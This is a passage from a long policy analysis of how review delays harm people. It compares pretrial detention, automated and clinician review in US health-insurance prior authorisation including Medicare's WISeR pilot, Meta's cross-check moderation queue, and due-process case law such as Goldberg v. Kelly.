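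The number of people in jail awaiting trial fell 44%, from 8,899 at the end of 2015 to 4,995 at the end of 2018, according to the state judiciary's annual report on the reform. About 1,700 of that decline came in 2016, while the courts were preparing for the new law. In a 2019 study, researchers at MDRC, a policy evaluation group, compared the results with earlier trends and found that defendants spent less time in jail in the month after arrest and that judges released more of them without conditions. Police also charged more people by summons, which sends them home without jail time.

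The judiciary compared defendants released in 2014 with those released in 2017. The share charged with a new serious offense before their case ended rose from 12.7% to 13.7%, and the court appearance rate fell from 92.7% to 89.4%. The comparison suggests that the state could keep thousands fewer people in jail with modest increases in crime and missed hearings, though it cannot prove that the reform caused these small changes.

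The evaluations cannot separate the effect of the score from the effects of ending money bail, the 48-hour deadline and the use of summonses. The deadline may have mattered as much as the software. ICE's tool also produced a score quickly, but nothing required a judge to review the case soon afterwards.

### What days in custody do to a defendant

The best-known estimate of the effects of jail before trial comes from *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018), which covers more than 400,000 criminal cases in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade. Which judge hears a bail case there depends largely on who is on duty, and some judges release more people than others. The paper isolates the effect of detention by comparing similar defendants who were assigned strict and lenient judges, much as Autor and colleagues compared disability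 applicants who were assigned fast and slow examiners.

The results apply to defendants whom some judges would release and others would not. The table shows what happens when judges release 100 of them within three days of the bail hearing instead of detaining them longer.

| Outcome for 100 such defendants | Effect of early release |
|---|---|
| Found guilty | 14 fewer |
| Miss a court date | About 16 more |
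| In formal employment three to four years later | About 9 more |
| New offenses overall | No clear change |

The fall in convictions comes mostly from guilty pleas. A defendant in jail may accept a plea bargain because it gets her out sooner than a trial would, and the conviction then makes it harder to find a job. *Distortion of Justice* (Stevenson 2018) used the same kind of comparison in Philadelphia alone and found that detention raised the chance of conviction by 13%, mainly because people who would otherwise have been acquitted or had their charges dropped pleaded guilty.

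Detention does prevent some harm. Released defendants commit more offenses before trial, and although they offend less later, that doesn't help the victims of the earlier offenses. Missed hearings also delay cases and take up police time. On the estimates in the table, for every 64 of these defendants that judges detain, ten fewer miss court, about nine more are convicted, and six more have no formal job years later.

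Dobbie and colleagues estimate the net benefit of releasing a defendant on whom judges would disagree at roughly $55,000 to $99,000, mostly because convictions reduce people's earnings so much and finding someone who missed court is fairly cheap. The estimate depends on the dollar values assigned to crimes and lost jobs. It doesn't apply to defendants whom nearly every judge would detain, where the danger to others may well be greater than the harm to the defendant. It also doesn't cover immigration detention, which ends in deportation or release rather than a criminal verdict.

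### Why release does not repay detention

HMRC could repay the child benefit it had withheld from eligible families, but ICE cannot return the days a person spent in jail. American law generally provides no compensation to people who were lawfully detained and later released, and a payment for lost wages would not restore child custody lost during detention. Hellerstein agreed with other judges that the loss of liberty is irreparable harm in itself. He added that a later bond hearing does not make up for the time already spent waiting for it.

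An acquittal doesn't repair the damage either, because it settles the charge but not the detention. Many defendants never reach trial because detention pushes them to plead guilty. Detention can also push people to give up their immigration cases. After 53 days in custody, Velesaca wanted to ask for permission to leave the country voluntarily, his lawyer told the court. He may have had other reasons, but someone who gives up isn't counted in the overturn rate, so the agency gets no signal that the hold was a mistake.

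Detaining a person before review is therefore much harder to justify than holding a payment. A weak flag can justify a short hold on £3,000, because the bank can release the money with interest, but it can't justify weeks in jail. Detention may still be right where the danger is serious, but a judge then has to confirm it within days, and someone has to bear the consequences if no judge is available. When the New York court ran out of time, the person stayed in jail, whereas a held Pix payment goes through if time runs out.

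A rule that releases everyone after a missed deadline would be dangerous in a month like May 2020, when the court had far too few staff. The rule could apply first to people whom ICE's own tool rates as low risk. Under the stricter scoring, the New York office arrested 322 of them in 28 months, fewer than three a week. A single judge could have reviewed each case within 48 hours with little effect on the rest of the docket.

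## Prior authorisation in American health insurance

American health insurers often pay for a treatment only if they have approved it in advance, a practice called prior authorisation. The doctor sends a request with the patient's records, and the insurer checks whether its coverage rules allow the treatment. Patients may go ahead without approval and risk paying the bill themselves, but few can afford to do that for a spinal operation. Most wait for a decision, so the review delays their treatment even though the insurer withholds only money.

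Insurers are automating prior authorisation so that software may approve a request in seconds, but only a clinician may refuse one. By contrast, after June 2017 the risk tool used by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could still recommend detention but could no longer recommend release.

### Approval by software, denial by a clinician

California enacted Senate Bill 1120 in September 2024. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), the law bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other health professional may decide what is medically necessary, based on the patient's own records.

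The first draft of the California Legislature's *CA SB1120* would have required a physician to supervise software that informed any decision, including approvals. The final law bans software only from denying, delaying or modifying care, so insurers can probably let it approve requests. A strict reader could object that an approval is also a finding of medical necessity, which the law reserves for clinicians. According to the California State Senate, the state's medical association sponsored the bill and nobody opposed it at that stage. Insurers had little reason to oppose it, since automatic approvals save them work.

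The ban on delay is harder to apply. When software doesn't approve a request, the patient waits for a clinician to review it, so on a literal reading almost every deferral would break the law. In practice, deadlines limit that wait. *California SB 1120* (2024) gives insurers at most 72 hours in urgent cases, counted from when they receive the information they reasonably need, so an insurer that reasonably asks for one more scan gets more time.

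### A thousand requests

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests at once. In 800 of them, the treatment clearly meets the coverage rules, and a clinician needs ten minutes to confirm it. The other 200 are unclear and take 40 minutes each. Ten clinicians who each spend 320 minutes a day on reviews need five days for all 1,000. If they review the requests in random order, patients wait an average of two and a half days, whether their cases are clear or not.

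The table shows the average wait in working days if software approves the 800 clear cases at once.

| | 800 clear cases | 200 unclear cases | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten clinicians review everything | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Software approves 800, ten clinicians | 0 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Software approves 800, five clinicians | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Software approves 800, two clinicians | 0 | 6.25 | 1.25 |

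The software handles the clear cases, which make up 80% of the total but only half of the work because they were quick to review. With the same ten clinicians, the unclear cases wait half as long as before, and nobody waits longer. Only the fifth of patients with unclear cases still wait.

The insurer may, though, cut its clinicians in line with the number of cases, from ten to two. The unclear cases would then wait two and a half times as long as they did when clinicians reviewed everything. If another 1,000 requests arrive every Monday, two clinicians never catch up, because each week brings 8,000 minutes of work and they can do 3,200. The average wait for the first 1,000 patients is still half what it was, and the median is zero. An insurer could truthfully publish both figures while its unclear cases waited longer than before.

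Some cases are unclear only because a page of the records is missing. But the coverage rules are harder to apply to seriously ill patients, who are more likely to have several conditions or to need an unusual treatment because the standard one has failed. If 100 of the 1,000 patients are seriously ill and 60 of those have unclear cases, the seriously ill make up 10% of all patients but 30% of those who wait.

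The insurer also sets the confidence threshold for automatic approval. A higher threshold helps the insurer avoid paying for unnecessary care and makes more patients wait for human review, even if the software denies no requests.

### Federal deadlines and the insurers' pledge

The Interoperability and Prior Authorization rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, set national deadlines that took effect on January 1, 2026. Insurers must answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven calendar days, according to CMS (2024), and must give a specific reason when they refuse. Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs* adds that an insurer can extend the seven days to 14. The rule covers private plans for Medicare patients and the programs for people with low incomes. It doesn't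 cover insurance through an employer, and its deadlines don't apply to plans sold on the federal marketplace.

The rule also makes insurers publish yearly figures, with the first due by March 31, 2026. CareSource's *Wisconsin Marketplace 2025 Interoperability Prior Authorization Report* covers a marketplace plan that the deadlines exclude and whose own target was 15 days. The plan approved 82% of about 45,700 standard requests and denied 18%. The median wait was four days and the average six, so some patients waited much longer than the typical one. By Little's law, about 750 requests were pending on average.

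These figures don't show which patients waited longest. The health policy organization KFF concluded that the published data offer little insight because insurers combine all treatments in one total and don't have to report why they deny requests, according to *Insurers have cut prior auth requirements by 11%* in Becker's Hospital Review.

*Health Plans Take Action to Simplify Prior Authorization*, a June 2025 pledge from the insurers' trade body, AHIP, commits insurers to giving at least 80% of electronic approvals in real time in 2027, if the request includes all the clinical documents. Medical professionals will continue to review any request for which an insurer withholds approval for clinical reasons.

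The promise covers 80% of approvals, which is less than 80% of requests. At CareSource's approval rate, 1,000 complete electronic requests produce 820 approvals, of which the insurer must give 656 at once. The other 164 approvals and all 180 denials can take as long as the law allows. Many requests don't arrive electronically. RealClearHealth's *Prior Authorization* (2025) cites an industry estimate that only 35% of medical plans had a fully electronic process in 2024. If 35% of requests were electronic, the promise would cover about 230 of every 1,000 requests.

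The target also counts only approvals, so an insurer could improve its result by denying requests it would otherwise approve slowly. If the insurer had instead denied 100 of the 164 requests it approved slowly, the share of its approvals made in real time would have risen from 80% to 91%. Nothing suggests that insurers plan to do this, but a target for all requests would remove the incentive.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

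Original Medicare, the part of the program in which the government pays doctors directly, has rarely required prior authorization. That changed in six states in January 2026 with the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which will run until the end of 2031. It covers about a dozen kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and some spinal operations. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) sets out the process:

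1. The doctor sends a request to a private technology company that CMS has hired for the state.
2. The company's software may approve it.
3. If the software doesn't, a clinician with relevant expertise must review the case before the company can refuse it.
4. After a refusal, the doctor can send the request again as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician.

CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* gives the companies three days to decide a normal request and two for an urgent one, and says the aim is automatic approval "wherever possible". A doctor can also treat the patient sooner by not asking first, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it. That review can take weeks or months, and the doctor may never be paid.

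CMS pays each company a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not end in a paid claim, and nothing for an approval. CMS argues that the safeguards outweigh this incentive, because companies bear the cost of repeated requests, lose the payment if an appeal succeeds and earn less if audits find errors. But according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued for the program's records, a low quality score cuts payments by only 5% to 10%. A company could make up for a 10% cut by refusing 11% more requests, provided resubmissions and appeals did not reverse the refusals.

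### Missed deadlines in 2026

CMS sent letters to four of the six companies between January and March, Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*.

| Company | State | Problem that CMS raised |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
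| Innovaccer | Ohio | Online portal still closed a month after its due date |
| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete decision letters and questionable patterns of denials |

Genzeon and Zyter blamed a rushed start. Zyter added that its problems were technical and did not affect the clinical review. The patient still has to wait, because her hospital can't act on a decision it hasn't received.

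About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio company, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until it was ready. Yet in March Ohio doctors complained of long waits, and one had waited more than a month and a half for the tracking number that goes on the claim. The records don't show how many requests Innovaccer approved automatically.

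*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) presents the first thousand pages of the records, which include a request that went unanswered for 83 days. Two of the companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. A clinician must review every refusal, so more than half of Virtix's requests needed clinician review, and the software could spare far fewer patients the wait than in the example with 800 automatic approvals. According to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), CMS has required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit. Its other remedies include withholding payments and ending the contract, but none of them gives an approval to a patient whose deadline has passed.

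Since June, doctors in Washington with an approval rate of 80% or more have received a one-year exemption from review, according to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026). Their patients don't wait for approval, although up to a fifth of these doctors' requests might have failed a review.

The pilot also reduced use of the affected services by about 20% compared with other states in the first half of 2026, and use of steroid injections by about 15%, according to a research letter in the medical journal JAMA, reported in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. The researchers could not tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or needed.

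Delay may explain some of the fall. If every patient got her injection four weeks later than before, volumes in the first half of the year would drop by 15% (four weeks out of 26) even if nobody went without. Hanson cites an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, in which procedures that used to be finished in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. The hospitals lose income because of the program, which may bias their answers, and other states may have shorter waits, so delay probably doesn't explain the whole fall. If delay explains much of it, volumes should recover in the second half of the year.

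### What delay does to patients

The most quoted evidence of harm is the yearly survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organization in the United States. *Prior auth continues to crush physicians* (Becker's Physician Leadership, 2026) reports that 1,000 practicing physicians answered the latest survey in December 2025. According to the AMA, 26% said prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event for a patient, such as hospitalization, permanent impairment or death. Medical Economics (2026) reports that 20% said it had led to a patient's hospitalization.

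The survey relies on reports from doctors, who have an interest in the result because prior authorisation takes up their time and reduces their income. The doctors also judged for themselves whether the delay had caused the harm. The survey doesn't show how often harm occurs, because a doctor who has seen one such case in years of practice gives the same answer as one who sees them every month. It does suggest that serious cases are not confined to a few clinics.

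Clinical studies measure the effect of delay more directly. *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay* (Hanna, King and colleagues, 2020) combined 34 studies with about 1.3 million patients and found a 6% to 8% higher risk of death for each four weeks that cancer surgery was delayed. If 200 of 1,000 patients would have died within five years without a delay, an 8% higher risk means about 14 more deaths. If the harm grows evenly from day to day, a seven-day wait would add three or four.

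Insurance was only one of many reasons these patients waited, and those who waited longest may have differed in ways the studies could not fully correct for. The result also doesn't apply to the WISeR treatments. CMS left out emergencies and care that would be dangerous to delay, and it avoided linked treatments such as those for cancer because prior authorization might disrupt them. But EFF found a June 2025 planning document with options for adding more urgent services in later years, including cancer treatment and air ambulances.

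For back pain and incontinence, the harm is mostly the days spent in pain or distress, which a later approval cannot undo. One Ohio doctor described three patients crying at the bedside while they waited to hear about an operation for a fractured vertebra. Fu (2026) reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* that patients in Washington with severe incontinence could wait weeks for an appeal after a refusal. These accounts come from people with complaints, so they show what a long wait is like but not how common long waits are.

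Some evidence suggests that prior authorization does not always harm patients. Medicare has long required it for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips. CMS cites an evaluation that found no rise in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths, even though some patients had been refused.

### Unsafe care and reviews that take seconds

Insurers answer that the treatments they stop can also cause harm. An operation can cause pain, bleeding or infection, so the wait protects a patient who does not need one. CMS cites a study that linked treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse to as many as 6,700 premature deaths among Medicare patients. AHIP's *Improving Prior Authorization for Patients & Providers* (2025) reports that an estimated 25% of American health spending is unnecessary.

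The 25% figure overstates what prior authorization can save, because it includes waste from poor coordination and outdated technology. CMS's own document gives a much smaller figure for low-value care in Original Medicare, $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion in 2022, although that estimate may not cover every kind of waste. The safety argument is stronger. It justifies checking treatments that are often useless or risky, such as knee arthroscopy for arthritis, but not leaving a request unread for 83 days.

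Critics reply that the clinician's review may be a formality. They told TechTarget that reviewers with heavy workloads tend to follow the software's recommendation. In the AMA survey, only 24% of physicians said that appropriately qualified clinicians consistently did the reviews.

The best-known example comes from 2023, when the news organization ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The claims were for care that patients had already received, so nobody was waiting for treatment. But a doctor who refused prior authorization at that speed could not be basing the decision on the patient's own records, as California now requires.

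Deadlines can make the problem worse if the insurer has too few reviewers. In the example with 200 unclear cases and two clinicians, a limit of five working days leaves 16 minutes for each file, when each needs 40. The clinicians must either miss the deadline or read less. Approving everything would also meet the deadline, but a company that earns money only from refusals has little reason to do so.

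Requiring a human to issue denials protects patients partly because each denial then takes a clinician's paid time, while software can approve a request for almost nothing. If the clinician spends only a second on each denial, this protection disappears, and the patient has waited in a queue for a decision that the software had in effect already made.

Regulators could detect this by comparing the number of refusals with the hours that clinicians spent on them. CareSource publishes figures on decisions and waiting times but not on reviewers' time. Of its 8,225 standard denials, 332 (4%) ended in approval on appeal, but this is little evidence about the rest because many patients and doctors never appeal. Members of Congress have asked CMS how long doctors wait to speak to a reviewer under WISeR and how many refusals are reversed afterwards, according to Healthcare Dive.

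## Meta's cross-check queue and harmful posts left online

Meta usually removes a post from Facebook or Instagram as soon as software or a reviewer finds that it breaks the rules. Under a system called cross-check, it usually leaves such posts up if they come from politicians, celebrities, large advertisers or other selected accounts, until more senior staff confirm the finding. The wait therefore affects anyone pictured in the post, anyone it abuses and everyone else who sees it.

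The fullest account of cross-check is the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022. Meta set up the Board as an independent body to review its moderation decisions. The Board took up cross-check after the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021 on documents from Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee. Meta fully answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions but did not tell it which accounts were on the cross-check lists.

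Meta justifies the extra reviews by the number of mistakes it makes. At the time, it tried to remove or restrict about 100 million posts a day, so even at 99% accuracy it would have made about a million mistakes a day. It told the Board that it generally put preventing wrong removals ahead of limiting views of harmful posts, because of "the perception of censorship".

### Up to five reviews before removal

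Cross-check has two queues. The list queue is for accounts that Meta has chosen in advance, about 660,000 in October 2021 according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. The algorithm queue, which Meta extended to all users in early 2022, takes posts that software ranks as a priority for a second look.

A post in the list queue could go through five reviews before Meta removed it:

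1. Software or a reviewer finds that the post breaks a rule.
2. A regional team that knows the language and country checks the finding.
3. The Early Response Team, which can make exceptions for newsworthy posts, checks it again and may remove the post.
4. In difficult cases, that team consults policy specialists, lawyers and public relations staff.
5. In rare cases, Meta's senior leadership decides.

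If anyone after the first step finds the post acceptable, the process stops and the post stays up. Removal therefore requires every reviewer to agree, so the process is much more likely to leave up a post that breaks the rules than to remove one that doesn't. Suppose each reviewer is wrong about one post in ten, independently of the others. Two extra reviews would clear 19% of the posts that break the rules, and four would clear 34%. With two extra reviews, only 1% of the permitted posts would come down. According to Meta's own research, quoted by the Board, people see harmful posts because of wrong reversals as well as delay.

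Meta decided who got cross-check protection partly by how senior an executive would have to deal with a mistake. Accounts in the United States and Canada made up 20% of the lists and produced 42% of the posts reviewed, although only 9% of Facebook's monthly users lived there. Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add an account to the lists.

Business partners also have a dedicated contact at Meta they can complain to about wrong removals. People who report a partner's post have no such contact, and Meta doesn't tell them that the post will wait for extra review. Meta therefore hears much more about mistakes that harm the account holder than about delays that harm others.

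### How long the posts stayed up

Meta gave the Board these figures for the list queue, mostly from 2021 and early 2022.

| | Time |
|---|---|
| Target for the regional team, depending on severity | 12 to 120 hours |
| Average time to a final decision | More than 5 days |
| Average for posts from the United States | About 12 days |
| Average for Afghanistan and Syria | About 17 days |
| Longest wait | 222 days |

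The overall average was probably well above five days. If the 42% of posts that came from the United States and Canada all waited 12 days, they would bring the average to five days even if Meta had decided every other post instantly. The figures may cover different periods, which would explain part of the gap.

Meta handled several thousand cross-check reviews a day in late 2021, most of them in the algorithm queue. If the list queue received 1,000 posts a day and each waited five days, Little's law implies that 5,000 flagged posts would have been online awaiting review at any one time.

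According to Meta, the posts that waited longest were those it had rated low severity, such as suspected spam. The Board was not convinced that Meta applied these priorities consistently, and cited a case reported by the Wall Street Journal. The Brazilian footballer Neymar, who had more than 100 million followers, posted a video with intimate images of another person without consent. The video stayed online for over a day and was viewed 56 million times on Facebook and Instagram before Meta removed it, according to an internal review reported by the Guardian. Meta blamed "a delay in reviewing the content due to a backlog at the time". It told the Board that it had only removed the content, although the normal penalty was to disable the account.

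### How many views happen during the wait

The Neymar post came down much sooner than the average post in the queue and still reached tens of millions of people. Meta acknowledges that most views happen when a post is fresh. If the number of new views halves after each fixed period, the half-life, the share of a post's views that have already happened is:

share of views = 1 − 2^(−wait / half-life)

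With a half-life of 24 hours, a post gets half of its views on the first day, a quarter on the second, and 97% within five days. Meta did not give the Board a half-life, and it surely varies between posts, so the table compares three assumed values.

| Time until removal | Half-life of 6 hours | Half-life of 24 hours | Half-life of 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 75% | 29% | 11% |
| 1 day | 94% | 50% | 21% |
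| 5 days | Nearly 100% | 97% | 69% |
| 12 days | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 94% |

Removal after 12 days, the American average, prevents almost no views under any of the three half-lives. Even Meta's fastest target would often be too slow. Assuming the Neymar post came down after exactly 24 hours, removing it at 12 hours would still have allowed 30 to 45 million views, depending on the half-life. To keep views below five million, Meta would have had to remove it within 45 minutes to two hours. Two consecutive human reviews could hardly be that fast unless staff were already waiting for the post.

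The calculation leaves out copies. The Board noted that people record and share posts from accounts with large audiences, and that those copies stay online after the original is gone. The person in an intimate video may also suffer from a single view by someone she knows, whatever the total number of views.

A post whose views fall off quickly does most of its harm early, whereas the tenth day of detention is about as bad as the first. The order in which reviewers open posts therefore matters. If views halve every 24 hours, a reviewer who opens a five-day-old post can prevent at most 3% of its views, while one who opens a new post can prevent nearly all of them. In a long backlog handled in order of arrival, every post reaches a reviewer too late to prevent most of its views. Meta ranked the list queue by the severity of the suspected breach, which helps, but a severe post from last week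 may have fewer views left to prevent than a milder one from this morning. Always taking the newest first would leave some old posts waiting indefinitely, so reviewers would still need a time limit for those.

### Most flags in the algorithm queue were wrong

The first check was often wrong, which made faster removal difficult. In the list queue, reviewers overturned 30% to 90% of its decisions in different periods over about a year. In the algorithm queue, they overturned about 80% in February 2022 and about 70% from March to May. At those rates, if Meta had immediately removed 100 posts in the algorithm queue, about 70 to 80 of them would have broken no rule.

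Meta has wrongly removed photographs of breast reconstruction after cancer surgery, journalists' reports from areas where banned armed groups operate, and posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it. Cross-check can protect people who post such material, and the Board agreed that Meta needed some system of this kind.

The overturn rates do not show how often Meta is wrong in general. The algorithm picks posts partly because they look like mistakes, so a high rate is a sign that it is picking well. Some reversals come from exceptions that ordinary reviewers are not allowed to make. A reviewer who is too lenient with a famous account also raises the rate, and Meta gave the Board no evidence that it checks whether the final decisions are right.

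The same regional teams review both queues, and they handle the list queue first because Meta guarantees a review to accounts on the list. The algorithm queue gets whatever capacity remains, with some help from contractors. If nobody has reviewed a post in the algorithm queue after two to four days, Meta applies the original decision and removes the post or covers it with a warning.

By the time this time-out removes a harmful post, 75% to 94% of its views have already happened, assuming a 24-hour half-life, so removal prevents little. Someone who wrote a post that broke no rules loses it for good, and the removal can count toward a suspension of her account. If the posts that timed out were like those that got a review, seven or eight in ten of these removals were mistakes. The true share is probably lower, because reviewers start with the posts the algorithm ranks highest.

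Each post from a listed account therefore took up reviewers' time that could have saved an ordinary user's post from a wrong removal, in addition to gathering views while it waited. The Board urged Meta to stop giving the lists automatic priority and to hire enough reviewers for both queues, instead of shortening the queue by having the algorithm select fewer posts.

### Hiding a post while it waits

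The Board also questioned whether Meta had to choose between leaving a post fully visible and removing it permanently. While a post waits, Meta could show it to fewer people, slow its spread, hide it behind a notice that review is pending, or take it down temporarily. The Board recommended that Meta hide or remove a post during review if the first check finds a severe breach, whoever posted it.

Hiding a post during review shifts the harm of the wait to the account holder. If a permitted post reappears after five days, it has lost about 97% of its views, assuming a 24-hour half-life and that Meta doesn't show it to followers again as new. A harmful post left online for five days gains the same share of its views. A longer wait therefore increases the potential harm of either treatment, but which one does less harm depends on the overturn rate and on how much worse it is for someone to see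 a harmful post than to miss a permitted one.

| Share of waiting posts that turn out to be permitted | Hiding does less harm if one harmful view is worse than losing |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4 permitted views |
| 70% | 2.3 permitted views |
| 80% | 4 permitted views |
| 90% | 9 permitted views |

Most people would accept losing far more than nine views of an ordinary post to prevent one view of an intimate video posted without consent, so hiding such a post makes sense even if the first check is usually wrong. For suspected spam, or a news report that mentions an armed group, leaving the post up is better given the overturn rates in the algorithm queue. This calculation assumes that permitted and harmful posts get the same number of views, and it ignores that news can lose its value in a day. If Meta promoted restored posts as new, it could repair some of the damage, and hiding would be easier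 to justify.

Meta accepted the recommendation in full and said that it already removed some extremely severe posts during review and reduced the visibility of others. That statement seems to conflict with the Board's finding that posts in both queues stayed fully accessible. Meta did not say which kinds of posts it removed or how many.

Meta rejected the Board's idea of setting the interim treatment partly by past overturn rates, for instance by acting sooner on types of breach where reviewers rarely reverse the first check. It argued that this could create "an assumption of a violation before the review is conducted". The objection is reasonable for rates by region or language, because a speaker would be treated according to other people's records. But leaving every post up also treats posts as if they broke no rules before anyone has reviewed them. Meta already uses an estimate of how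 likely the first check is to be wrong when it chooses posts for the algorithm queue, so it could use the same estimate to decide how visible they should be.

Meta also declined to publish how many views harmful posts get before it removes them, which would be the most direct measure of the harm caused by the delay. It should be able to produce this figure, since views help determine how many reviews some posts get. Meta instead pointed to its quarterly estimate of how much harmful content people see across its platforms, which doesn't separate out posts that stayed up during extra review.

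### Cross-check since 2023

The Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* relays Meta's claim that it had cleared all outstanding backlogs in the list queue. For 90% of the cases that arrived in the first half of 2023, the time to a decision and any removal was 96% shorter than in the second half of 2022. A cut of that size would turn a five-day wait into about five hours. If a post's views had a 24-hour half-life, the share that came before removal would fall from 97% to 13%.

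Meta reported a percentage rather than hours, so the actual wait is unknown. The figure also excludes a tenth of the cases, which probably include the slowest decisions. Still, the improvement suggests that much of the earlier delay came from too little review capacity, not from difficult decisions. Meta had promised the Board time limits for reviews and plans for surges. It had also said it would consider a time-out for the list queue during surges, which would subject celebrities to the same default as everyone else.

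Apart from the two queues, Meta exempted some accounts from particular rules, which blocked about a thousand removals a day in 2022. By mid-2023, it had cut the list of exempt accounts by 55%.

According to Turner's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2025), Meta's cross-check teams asked the Board in March 2025 how to extend the program to more users. As a result, Meta invested more in Dynamic Multi Review, which sends a post to several reviewers and follows the majority. If we again assume that each reviewer is wrong one time in ten, the two methods compare as follows.

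| | Harmful post stays up | Permitted post comes down |
|---|---|---|
| Two extra reviews, either of which can clear the post | 19% | 1% |
| Majority of three reviewers | 2.8% | 2.8% |

A majority vote protects the account holder slightly less but leaves far fewer harmful posts online. It needn't take much longer, because the third reviewer is needed only when the first two disagree, which happens 18% of the time in this example.

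Meta has also reduced the number of posts that need a second look. In January 2025 it announced changes to allow more speech, and by August it claimed to have cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% (Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025)). Fewer wrong flags mean shorter queues and fewer silenced users. But in its report on the second half of 2025, Meta describes a company-wide shift from automated detection to reports by users. If nobody reports a harmful post on the first day, it may get half of its views before it enters any queue. The time from flag to decision does not include this delay.

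At the end of 2025, Meta still listed eight of the ten cross-check recommendations in that report as in progress. One of them asks Meta to publish average and median decision times, overturn rates and the number of views on posts it wrongly left up. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta says it has begun to deploy more advanced AI systems to make enforcement more accurate. Better software could shorten the wait by making fewer false flags, but without the figures the Board asked for, outsiders cannot tell how long a flagged post from a famous account now stays online.

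### Legal deadlines for removal

For some kinds of posts, the law now limits the wait. The US Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, requires platforms to remove an intimate image published without consent, including one made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Platforms have had to comply since May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule. In the European Union, platforms must remove terrorist content within an hour of an order from a national authority.

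In Europe, the one-hour deadline starts after an official has decided the case, so the platform only has to carry out the order. The American deadline is 48 hours from a private request, and the platform has to judge within that time whether the claim is valid.

The American 48-hour deadline would have ruled out the 12-day average in Meta's list queue for these images, but many people can still see a post before it comes down. If a woman discovers and reports a video a day after someone posts it, and the platform takes the full 48 hours, the video will have had 88% of the views it would otherwise get, assuming a 24-hour half-life. A video like Neymar's could collect 56 million views in little more than a day and still come down in time to comply. The deadline helps most with images that would otherwise stay online for months and that people who know the victim could keep finding.

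The main objection to such deadlines is that they encourage wrongful removals. Under the Act, a platform is not liable for removing a lawful image in good faith, but it risks a penalty if it leaves an image up too long. British banks have a similar reason to hold doubtful payments. A platform with too few reviewers can comply most cheaply by removing everything that anyone reports.

The removal rule has been in force for less than five months, which is too short for good evidence on how often this happens. Meta's algorithm queue shows what can go wrong when posts are removed by default because nobody reviewed them before a time limit expired. Its overturn rates of 70% to 80% cannot be applied to intimate images, because nudity is easier to recognize than irony or condemnation, and the person in the picture usually knows whether she agreed to its publication. But a reviewer cannot tell from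 a picture whether the person consented, so someone could use a false claim to get a lawful image removed, such as a news photograph or a performer's own work.

A platform could lower both risks by hiding the image as soon as the request arrives and using the 48 hours for review. In the example above, the share of views that occur before the image disappears would fall from 88% to 50%. If the claim proves false, the person who posted the image loses two days of views instead of the whole post.

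## How courts and legislators weigh delay

A fixed limit, such as the 48 hours for intimate images, treats every case alike. When a government agency stops someone's payments, American courts have mostly weighed the harm of the wait, the risk of a mistake and the cost of more review. They do this under the Constitution's Due Process Clauses, which forbid the government to take a person's liberty or property, including welfare and disability benefits, without fair procedure. The clauses don't bind private companies, so Wells Fargo's customers could not have relied on them.

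### Welfare payments until the hearing

In the late 1960s, a New York City caseworker who doubted that a family still qualified for welfare could recommend ending it. The family had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file, and could send a written statement. If the official agreed with the caseworker, payments stopped at once. The family could speak to a decision maker only afterwards, at a hearing that state rules required within ten working days of the request. Counsel conceded in court that officials did not meet that deadline.

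*The Constitutional Minimum for the Termination of Welfare Benefits* (1969), a comment in the Michigan Law Review, describes a New York mother who lost her welfare because her landlady wrongly told officials that her husband visited every night. During the four months she waited for a hearing, she and her four small children lost their apartment over unpaid rent and moved in with her sister, who had nine children and was also on welfare. The children lost weight and fell ill.

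In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stops welfare payments. Justice Brennan reasoned that stopping them first may leave an eligible person without "the very means by which to live while he waits". He added that a person seeking food and shelter is less able to fight the welfare office, so the wait also makes a mistake harder to correct. The hearing can be informal, but recipients must be told the reasons for the cutoff, be able to speak and question witnesses, and have the case decided by an official who took no part in the original decision.

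The city argued that stopping payments at once saves public money, and that most people accept the decision anyway. Brennan conceded that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible families while they waited for a hearing, but said it could limit the loss by holding hearings promptly. Under this rule, a slow hearing costs the agency money, and the agency controls how many hearing officers it employs.

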